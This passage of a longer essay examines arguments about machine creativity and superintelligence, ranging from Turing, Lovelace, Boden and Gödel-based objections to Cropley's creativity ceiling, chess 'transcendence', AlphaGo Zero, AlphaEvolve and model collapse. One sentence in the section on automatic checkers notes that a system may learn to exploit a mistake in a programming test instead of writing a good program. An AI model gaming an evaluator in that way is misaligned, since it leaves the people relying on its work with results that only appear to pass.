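In the most famous reply, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described only the machines she knew about. She had no evidence that a machine could think for itself, but that is different from having evidence that none ever could.

Some people put her objection more strongly and say that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed a teacher had planted, or the result of following well-known principles. If being taught rules out originality, people aren't original either.

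Turing rejected the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict the next result from the earlier ones.

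In *No Ghost in the Machine*, a modern defence of Lovelace, Halpern objects that surprise is a poor guide. If a magician promises to make an elephant vanish, the audience is surprised when it vanishes, but also when the curtain opens and the elephant is still there. Halpern also thinks that crediting a computer with thought because its output looks thoughtful is like supposing that a CD player must have an orchestra inside.

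Halpern is right that surprising output doesn't prove creativity, since a broken calculator can be surprising too. The comparison with a CD player is weaker, because an orchestra had already played every note on the disc, whereas nobody had worked out the weights that Samuel's checkers program learned.

Turing's better reply was about learning. He estimated that sixty programmers could write a program to imitate an adult mind in about fifty years, if none of their work was discarded. He thought it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, so it is odd to say that the machine does only what somebody knows how to order it to do. Turing also argued that a machine can run on fixed basic rules and still change less fundamental ones as it learns. He compared this to the United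 States Constitution.

Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. If the pile is below a critical size, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away. In a larger pile, each neutron releases more than one other on average, and the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, so an idea put into one produces less than one new idea. A few are above it, and in those minds a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that does this.

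The comparison has some simple mathematics behind it. If each idea leads on average to m further ideas, and m is less than 1, a single idea eventually produces a total of

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

ideas, counting itself. That makes two ideas when m is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. Once m reaches 1, the sum has no limit. So a machine might seem almost sterile and be only a modest improvement away from producing ideas without end. But the formula counts ideas without asking whether they are any good, and a machine that produced endless nonsense would also be above critical size. Turing didn't offer the comparison as a proof. He called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

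### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

Creativity is usually defined as producing ideas or works that are both new and valuable. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added a third condition. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, quote her definition of it as the ability to come up with things that are "new, surprising and valuable". In her book *The Creative Mind*, first published in 1990, Boden described three ways of doing this:

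- **Combining** familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Shakespeare did this when he described sleep as something that knits up a frayed sleeve.
- **Exploring** what an existing set of rules allows. A composer who writes a new fugue keeps to the rules for fugues and finds something in them that nobody had found.
- **Changing the rules**, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. In the nineteenth century mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and the result was a new kind of geometry, which Einstein later needed for general relativity.

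Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who notices unaided that 1 + 3 + 5 is a square number, and that the pattern continues, has been creative in the personal sense. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) applies the same distinction to paintings and games of chess. A superintelligence would need to keep producing ideas that are new in history.

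There is no obvious reason a machine couldn't combine ideas or explore a set of rules. Turing's point about levels also applies to the apparently harder task of changing the rules, because a program can change the rules of geometry while still following its own. It could reverse Euclid's five postulates one at a time in a fraction of a second. People took about two thousand years to reverse the one about parallel lines, largely because they were trying to prove Euclid right. They had to recognise that a geometry without his assumption made sense and was worth studying.

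So the hard part of changing rules is telling a good change from the many useless ones. That is a serious problem, and Ashby's machines had it too, but difficulty in judging a change's value is no reason to think a machine can't break a rule.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to make Lovelace's standard precise in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that they called Turing's reply about surprise "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because a machine can surprise its designers through their carelessness without originating anything.

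A machine passes their test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, so it is not a hardware fault.
3. The designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Suppose a chess program plays a brilliant move. If its designer can say that the program looked twelve moves ahead and this move scored highest, the program fails.

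Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. On this view, even a machine that learns would fail, because its builders could work out what data it must have learned from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether this is true depends on how much detail an explanation needs. If designers must account for every step, they can't explain the output of any long program, so many dull programs pass. If they only need to say that the machine took some input, processed it and gave an answer, every machine fails. But the same description fits people, so nobody would count as creative.

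The test also measures how much the designers know, which isn't a property of the machine. A program that invented a new antibiotic by a method its designers couldn't follow would pass. If they worked out the method a year later, the program would fail, although neither it nor the antibiotic had changed. Most of us wouldn't treat a person this way. If neuroscientists one day explained exactly how Beethoven wrote his last quartets, he would still have been creative. Large neural networks may do well on the test simply because even their developers find them hard to understand.

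Riedl proposed a different test. A judge asks for a particular kind of work and sets conditions, and a referee vetoes any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. One of his examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge keeps adding conditions until the machine fails, and averaging over many judges gives a score. No story-writing program could pass in 2014. An ordinary chatbot can now write the talking-cat story in seconds, but Riedl set the standard at what an unskilled amateur can do, so a machine could pass and still be far from superintelligent.

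### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

Some people think mathematics proves that human insight goes beyond anything a computer can do. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published this argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

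If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, which amounts to proving the opposite of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which makes G true.

Lucas and Penrose argue roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a human mathematician could ever prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
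4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.
5. This works for any F, so no formal system, and no computer program, captures mathematical insight.

Critics usually attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. Since F is supposed to contain all of the mathematician's reasoning, the mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

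People don't seem to know that about themselves. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be basic laws of logic. In 1902, while the second volume of the work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that one of those principles led to a contradiction.

A defender can say that mathematicians find and correct such mistakes, and that their reasoning is sound in the long run. This may well be true, but a good record doesn't prove it, and a machine could come to believe the same about itself from its own record. The mathematician would also need to know which system F is. A program that matched a human mathematician might be so long that nobody could check whether it was consistent, or recognise its sentence G as a truth about their own reasoning.

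Turing had answered a simpler version of the argument in 1950. He objected that people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that such limits don't apply to the human intellect. He granted that we feel superior when we catch a machine in an error, but said that we beat only one machine at a time, and another might be cleverer. For instance, if a system cannot prove G, a second system can include G as an axiom. The second system has its own unprovable sentence, which a third can add, and a program can keep repeating this step.

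Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would rule out only computers that match every human insight. Penrose thinks the brain relies on undiscovered physics, and if it does, engineers might some day build a machine that relies on it too. People's advantage over computers would also matter little if it only let them recognise sentences like G, which hardly ever come up in ordinary mathematics. Gödel's theorem applies to every AI system, yet some have proved things that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

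### Uses that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman often asks how many uses there are for a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. There seems to be no complete list, and nobody can deduce the fourth use from the first three.

Kauffman, Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger turned this into an argument about AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). A living thing has to keep repairing and rebuilding itself or it dies, so it has goals of its own. These goals make the objects around it opportunities or obstacles, which psychologists call affordances. An organism can use an affordance that nobody could have listed in advance, while an algorithm works with symbols and operations that somebody fixed beforehand. The three conclude that an algorithm can't go beyond these to find a truly new use for something, and so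 algorithms can't achieve artificial general intelligence.

The argument is weakest where it infers a fixed list of uses from a fixed set of symbols. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar can produce 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, different texts of a hundred characters. The keyboard's maker determined which texts were possible but didn't list any uses for a screwdriver, and some of those texts describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. People also work with fixed equipment, since they can act on the world only through their muscles.

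An experiment from the 1990s shows the same thing in a physical circuit. Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He took a chip whose wiring a computer could rearrange, and ran a program that varied the wiring at random and kept the versions that did best. After a few thousand rounds the circuit worked. Some of its parts had no connection to the output, but when Thompson disabled them the circuit stopped working properly. The program had apparently found a use for physical side effects in the chip that no designer would have listed as components.

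Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could fairly answer that Thompson chose the goal. De Jaegher (2025) makes a similar point about AI in general in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*. AI is not alive and doesn't need or desire anything, and De Jaegher believes true creativity comes from things mattering.

Perhaps nothing matters to a machine, but people can still give it problems that matter to them. A new cancer drug would matter to patients even if it meant nothing to the system that found it. The objection is stronger when the machine has to choose the problem. Good scientists often notice questions nobody has asked, and caring about the subject probably helps. But a machine could look for neglected questions in other ways, such as by checking which answers would settle the most other questions, and nobody has shown that these methods must work less well.

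### The giant gourd

In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (2026), Zappulli connects creativity to perception. His main example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). A man called Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. People normally made gourds into water containers and ladles, so Huizi tries both. The container is too heavy to lift and the ladle is too big to dip into anything, so he destroys the gourd. When he tells his friend Zhuangzi, Zhuangzi asks why he didn't use the gourd to float on the rivers and lakes.

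Huizi had considered the uses his culture had taught him. As Zappulli reads Boden's theory, a creative person combines ideas they already have, and language models do much the same with pieces of text. He finds a different theory in the *Zhuangzi*, on which creativity means coming to see things in a new way. The world has its own structure, but that structure doesn't dictate how we see it, much as one inkblot can look like a bat or a pair of dancers. Zappulli thinks seeing things in a new way takes a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of understanding it, so he concludes that AI can't be genuinely creative.

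The story itself casts some doubt on this conclusion. Huizi had a living body and handled the gourd himself, but he failed. Zhuangzi solved the problem from a verbal description of a gourd that no longer existed. Zappulli could reply that Zhuangzi's idea drew on a life spent among gourds and rivers. That reply is reasonable, and it may explain why systems that learn only from text make silly mistakes about physical objects.

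But if machines can't be creative because they lack experience of the world, engineers can give them cameras, hands and time to experiment. Zappulli's argument rules out robots as well only if the body has to be *alive*. A robot might put a gourd in water, see it float and remember the result. It isn't obvious what being alive would add to that, unless creativity requires some inner experience that only living things have.

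### Does it matter how a machine gets its results?

In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a British brain surgeon, said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied by imagining an examiner who asks the machine why it compared somebody to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. If the machine defended its choices as well as a good student, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. That is a good reply about understanding, but it doesn't show that the machine feels anything.

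Berys Gaut gives a strong example in favor of defining creativity by the process. He imagines someone who knocks over pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person hasn't been creative. Gaut and others conclude that creativity requires intention. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) notes broad agreement that a method isn't creative if it depends mainly on guessing, luck or brute force.

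The psychologist Teresa Amabile defends the opposite view, that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from. Pearson and colleagues think both views are wrong, because requiring a conscious intention excludes much of what people ordinarily call creative, while looking only at the product counts the spilled paint as creative. They call something creative if its internal organisation gives it the ability to produce new, surprising and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. The person who spilled the paint doesn't meet this definition, because they couldn't do it again. A black box that kept producing masterpieces would meet it, even if we could learn nothing about its intentions.

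They base part of their case on how people use the word "creative". They found that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in books from about 2017, though they admit that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, and the same seems true of creativity. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) reserves the word "genuine" for systems that take part in a continuing exchange with a meaningful environment, but doesn't require them to be conscious.

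We can decide whether superintelligence is possible without settling whether a machine can be truly creative. Suppose the best laboratory in the world discovers two important drugs in ten years, and a machine discovers two hundred. Even if the machine felt nothing, intended nothing and wasn't really creative, it would still have surpassed the laboratory at discovering drugs. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing how well minds perform, whether or not they are conscious.

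A machine's lack of some inner process is therefore an argument against superintelligence only if that process is needed for new and valuable results. Otherwise, a machine could surpass us without it. If the process is needed, machines without it should produce worse results than people, and we can check whether they do. Neither Jefferson's sonnet nor Gaut's paint supports the claim that it is needed, because in both examples the work itself could be excellent.

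A few works depend on who made them. A machine can't write a truthful memoir of its childhood in Lisbon, and a love letter loses something if a program wrote it. People may keep preferring human art for similar reasons. These limits affect what a machine's work can mean to us, but a system could have all of them and still be superintelligent.

How a machine produced its good ideas is still evidence of whether it can produce more. A system that only rearranges what people have written might stop producing valuable ideas, or never get beyond the level of the people it learned from. The engineer David Cropley has tried to calculate how creative a language model can be at most.

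## Does learning from human work hold a machine to human level?

Developers begin by training a language model to predict what people have written. A model that did this perfectly would write exactly as people do, mistakes included, so it seems able to equal us but never surpass us.

David Cropley, an engineering professor at the University of South Australia, calculated that the creativity of a large language model can't exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. He published the calculation in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* in November 2025.

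### Cropley's calculation

Cropley measures creativity by multiplying novelty by effectiveness. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains that the calculation starts from how a model picks its next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very probable. It fits well but surprises nobody. "Red wrench" would surprise everybody and make no sense. Cropley concluded that a model can gain novelty only by giving up effectiveness, and he assumed that it loses exactly as much of one as it gains of the other. If E is the effectiveness, the novelty is 1 − E, and

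creativity = E × (1 − E) = 1/4 − (E − 1/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the result is never more than 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when E is 1/2. If effectiveness is the probability of the word, p, the formula becomes p × (1 − p). A word with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.09, one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.5 scores the maximum, 0.25.

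Cropley placed 0.25 on a scale of human creativity, at the border between everyday amateur work and professional work. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that AI can "never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles". This is a claim about present methods, and he adds that a new architecture might do better. But nearly all leading AI companies build on language models, so the claim would matter a great deal if it were true.

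The algebra is correct, but the figure of 0.25 comes entirely from the assumption that novelty and effectiveness add up to one. The formula applies equally to human writing. A language model can assign a probability to every word of *Middlemarch*, and no word would score more than 0.25. Cropley would presumably answer that the worth of a human writer's words doesn't depend on how probable they are. But then the worth of a machine's words needn't depend on it either, because a sentence works equally well whoever wrote it.

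### Does a probable word make a dull book?

A work can be highly original even if every word in it is fairly predictable. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has a probability of one half given the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A text of a thousand words, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁶. Cropley's formula scores words, but originality usually lies in the plot, the argument or the proof.

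The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. The answer to a hard problem may be very improbable given only the question, but nearly certain after the model has written three pages of correct working. The answer would then score close to zero for novelty in Cropley's formula, even if nobody had known it before.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined whether unusual wording makes writing creative. Twenty-six professional writers closely read short passages, half from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half by language models. They judged whether each expression made sense, suited its context and seemed original, and the researchers counted it as creative if it did all three. The researchers then measured how rare the wording was in the models' training text.

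Rarer wording was more likely to be creative, but the writers rejected about 91 percent of the expressions in the rarest quarter. About a quarter of the creative expressions used wording that was more common than average. One writer praised the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses very ordinary words. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) similarly found that perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is, reflects fluency rather than novelty.

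The same experiment also gives Cropley some support. In text by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, expressions with rarer wording tended to suit their context less well. The human fiction showed no such effect, so the human authors seem to have avoided a trade-off that these models faced. In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, both 2025 models, the odds of an expression being creative were only about half those in the human text. This is decent evidence that those models wrote less inventively than *New Yorker* authors, but much weaker evidence of a ceiling, since published fiction in *The New Yorker* is a high standard and the models were only a few years into their development.

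The trade-off is also looser than the formula requires. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between ratings of originality and usefulness for answers to the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. If novelty were always one minus effectiveness, the correlation would be −1. At −0.49, one rating accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, which allows for many answers that are both original and useful.

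*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the trade-off more carefully. A program picks each new token at random, using the model's probabilities. Developers can adjust these with a setting called temperature, T, which in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A higher temperature makes the text more varied but increases factual errors. This trade-off constrains a model at any given stage of its training, but it doesn't set a maximum for accuracy or inventiveness. A better model can be both more accurate and more inventive than a worse one at the same temperature.

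Cropley's calculation also assumes, as Dolan points out, that a system writes one word after another and hands over the result. A system can instead write many drafts and keep the best. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, James Lei, who runs a legal technology company, described creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". Most of the critics in that article use AI in their businesses, so they aren't neutral, but the arithmetic supports Lei's point. If one draft in a thousand is excellent, 3,000 independent drafts have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, though a person or a machine then has to recognise it.

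### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Even a pure imitator can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They took about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in each game, written as a string of text, without being given a board or the rules.

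Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally wins well over 90 percent of the time, so the first model was far stronger than the players it learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

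The improvement depended on a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays as if it picked one of its teachers at random for every move. On any set of positions, its average result is the average of theirs:

score of the imitator = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so Zhang and colleagues proved that this imitator never beats its best teacher, as long as all the teachers contribute equally in every position. The argument that a copy can at best equal the original is therefore sound for this kind of copy.

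Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to play the most popular move. Suppose that 40 percent of the teachers would play one move and 30 percent would play each of two others. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the popular move 40 percent of the time. At 0.1 it plays it about 90 percent of the time, and near zero it almost always does, so the move is in effect chosen by a vote among the teachers.

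Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If three players each find the right move 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

or 64.8 percent. With eleven players the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, and with 101 about 98 percent. No individual has become any better at chess.

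Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move. Since different players blunder in different positions, the vote removes many of those blunders.

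A majority vote can't remove errors that everyone makes. Suppose every player falls for the same trap in a quarter of positions, and in the rest each independently finds the right move 80 percent of the time. Each player is then right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority of eleven is right about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of a million is right only 75 percent of the time, because all of them fall for the trap in the other quarter of positions.

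This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them. In positions that came up often, mostly near the beginning or end of a game, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in weaker players' games. Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure variety in other positions. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player with random mistakes added.

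A rating of 1500 is far below the level of the best human players. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues looked for other ways an imitator could do better than its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Then they trained small language models on the paragraphs and tested how many facts about that world the models got right.

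The researchers first gave each expert the truth about 20 percent of the facts and a random falsehood about each of the others. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. Only about a fifth of the experts were right about each fact, but the truth was usually still the most common answer because the falsehoods were scattered over many different answers.

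People often share the same misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tried experts who specialise in different subjects. A model could then do better than every expert even if most people were wrong about a subject, as long as those who understood it wrote about it more than the others. With enough of these specialists, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each one knew only 1 percent of the facts. A chatbot that can discuss both contract law and beekeeping has a similar advantage over most lawyers and beekeepers.

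The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, and the question would ask for the birthplace of the book's author. The model answered 34 percent of these correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 percent correctly. Combining what different people know is a large part of research, so this ability is more relevant to superintelligence than correcting blunders. But some expert knew every fact the model used. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

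### Learning from the game itself

A machine can go further if it learns from results as well as from people. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone in an open area of the board, and professional commentators thought it had made a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in the right place to help AlphaGo win. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), AlphaGo had estimated that only one human player in 10,000 would have chosen the move.

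Cropley wrote about language models, but move 37 shows the problem with using probability to measure worth. The probability of a person playing it, p, was 0.0001, so p × (1 − p) gives it a creativity of about 0.0001. AlphaGo still played it because, besides considering how likely a person was to play each move, it looked ahead and estimated which moves led to wins.

The next version did without human games altogether. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the researchers warn that human data may "impose a ceiling" on a system that learns from it. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and knew only the rules. It trained in a loop:

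1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p, and the current player a predicted result, v.
2. A search program uses these to explore 1,600 continuations, and produces improved move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks its move from π and carries on until the game ends with a winner, recorded as z (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss).
4. A training program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

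Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss for each position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network something better to learn from. The rules of Go determine z, so the loop keeps receiving correct information about who won. Samuel's checkers program improved against itself in a broadly similar way in the 1950s.

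After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

To compare the two ways of learning directly, Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design only to predict the moves of human experts. This network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train.

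AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later preferred some that professionals hadn't known. It also learned in an odd order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

Go is unusually convenient for machine learning because its rules are complete, a computer can easily play millions of games, and every game has a winner. Medicine and politics have none of these advantages.

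### Problems with an automatic checker

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often score a model's answers. Suppose a language model can prove a certain theorem only once in 200 attempts. In 1,000 attempts it will produce about five proofs, which the proof checker Lean can pick out for the model to learn from. Developers can then move on to harder theorems, including ones that nobody has proved, so what the model can learn isn't limited to the level of human mathematicians.

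Learning from human work still helps here, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. A program that typed symbols at random would practically never prove anything interesting. Imitating people makes the model good enough that some of its attempts work, and it can then learn from the ones the checker confirms. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which combined language models with the search and reinforcement learning that DeepMind had developed for games. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

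Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores the results in a database and starts further changes from the promising versions. This is close to the chance and testing that Ashby had in mind in 1952, except that the variations come from a model trained on a great deal of code and are much better than random.

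One result concerned multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that 49 remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a method with 48.

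Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but a computer can split a large matrix into 4 × 4 blocks, split those blocks again, and save at every stage. For matrices with about a million rows, which need ten stages, the number of multiplications falls by about 19 percent:

1 − (48/49)¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

That doesn't make the method 19 percent faster in practice, because computers also spend time adding and moving numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but doesn't claim it runs faster. AlphaEvolve's method is still a good counterexample to the idea that a system built on human text can only repeat what people know. Thousands of specialists knew Strassen's method, and nobody had published a better one for this case in 56 years.

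Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in 20 percent. Later uses included engineering. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system improved a model for planning power flow through electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the model found workable solutions from 14 percent to over 88 percent.

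The evaluator has to measure the right thing. If a programming test contains a mistake, a system may learn to exploit the mistake instead of writing a good program, and more training will make it better at doing so.

### Models that learn from their own output

Another worry is that machines that learn from other machines will get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. One model writes text, a second learns from it and writes more, a third learns from that, and the quality declines with each generation. The best-known paper on this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes how the models gradually forget the original data and end up producing repetitive and often meaningless text.

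*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations of models. Each generation learns from a limited sample, its network can't represent the sample perfectly, and its training procedure doesn't find the best possible weights.

Limited samples do damage because rare things disappear. Suppose one in a thousand sentences in the original text uses a certain idiom, and a model writes a thousand sentences, each with the same chance of using it. The chance that the idiom never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later model. The same thing happens to unusual facts and styles, so the text drifts towards whatever was most common.

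If model collapse were unavoidable, it would be a serious obstacle once the supply of human text ran short. Later work suggests that it depends on how developers handle the data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared throwing away the old data in each generation with keeping it and adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times the original error if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

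1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many generations follow. Real developers normally keep their human data, so this is the more realistic case.

Checking the new data helps more. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers kept only the model-written examples that passed some test. Models trained on these examples did much better than models trained on unselected ones, and in some settings better than models trained on the full set of human-written examples. Companies now routinely generate training data by machine, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a general framework for doing so.

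AlphaGo Zero kept improving while learning only from its own games, 29 million of them in the longer of its training runs. The result of each game showed which moves were worth learning from. A chain of language models that copy one another has no such signal to correct it, so errors accumulate.

Some researchers are more pessimistic. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes model collapse as a problem that even a small share of machine-written text can trigger and that larger models don't escape. This may be true when such text enters the training data unnoticed and unchecked, which is becoming harder to prevent as machines write more of the internet.

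### Where nobody can keep score

Self-play, proof checking and program search all need a reliable signal of success. Such signals are scarce for taste, judgement and long projects, all of which superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires.

Models often judge their own work badly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models revising their own text usually stop improving it after a few rounds. They often fail to correct a mistake even when told where it is, and faulty reflection can strengthen a false belief.

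Judging other writing is also difficult. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found that slightly rewording the instructions changed language models' verdicts on creativity. Saakyan and colleagues, however, found that the best models were much better than chance at identifying expressions that expert writers considered original, and that one model's ratings agreed with experts' preferences on a separate set of texts. The models still had trouble noticing expressions that didn't suit their context, and noticing these is a large part of an editor's job.

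Developers can train a separate model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the score. *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*, a forum post, says this has worked fairly well for images, where the predicted ratings come close to most people's judgement. But pushing the score too high makes images look alike, which is why many pictures from the image generator Midjourney have a recognisable look. The score is also limited by the raters' judgement, so it may bring back the human limit that self-play avoids.

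Long projects pose a different problem, because their results arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. A system that learned only from the final results of month-long projects, one at a time, would need more than 400,000 years to complete as many. Running projects in parallel would help. Learning from intermediate steps would also help, but someone has to know whether each step was a good one, and in research that can take years to find out.

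Hassabis thinks true invention will need more than move 37. He would want a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Scoring such an invention is much harder than scoring a game of Go. People found out how good Go was by playing it for thousands of years.

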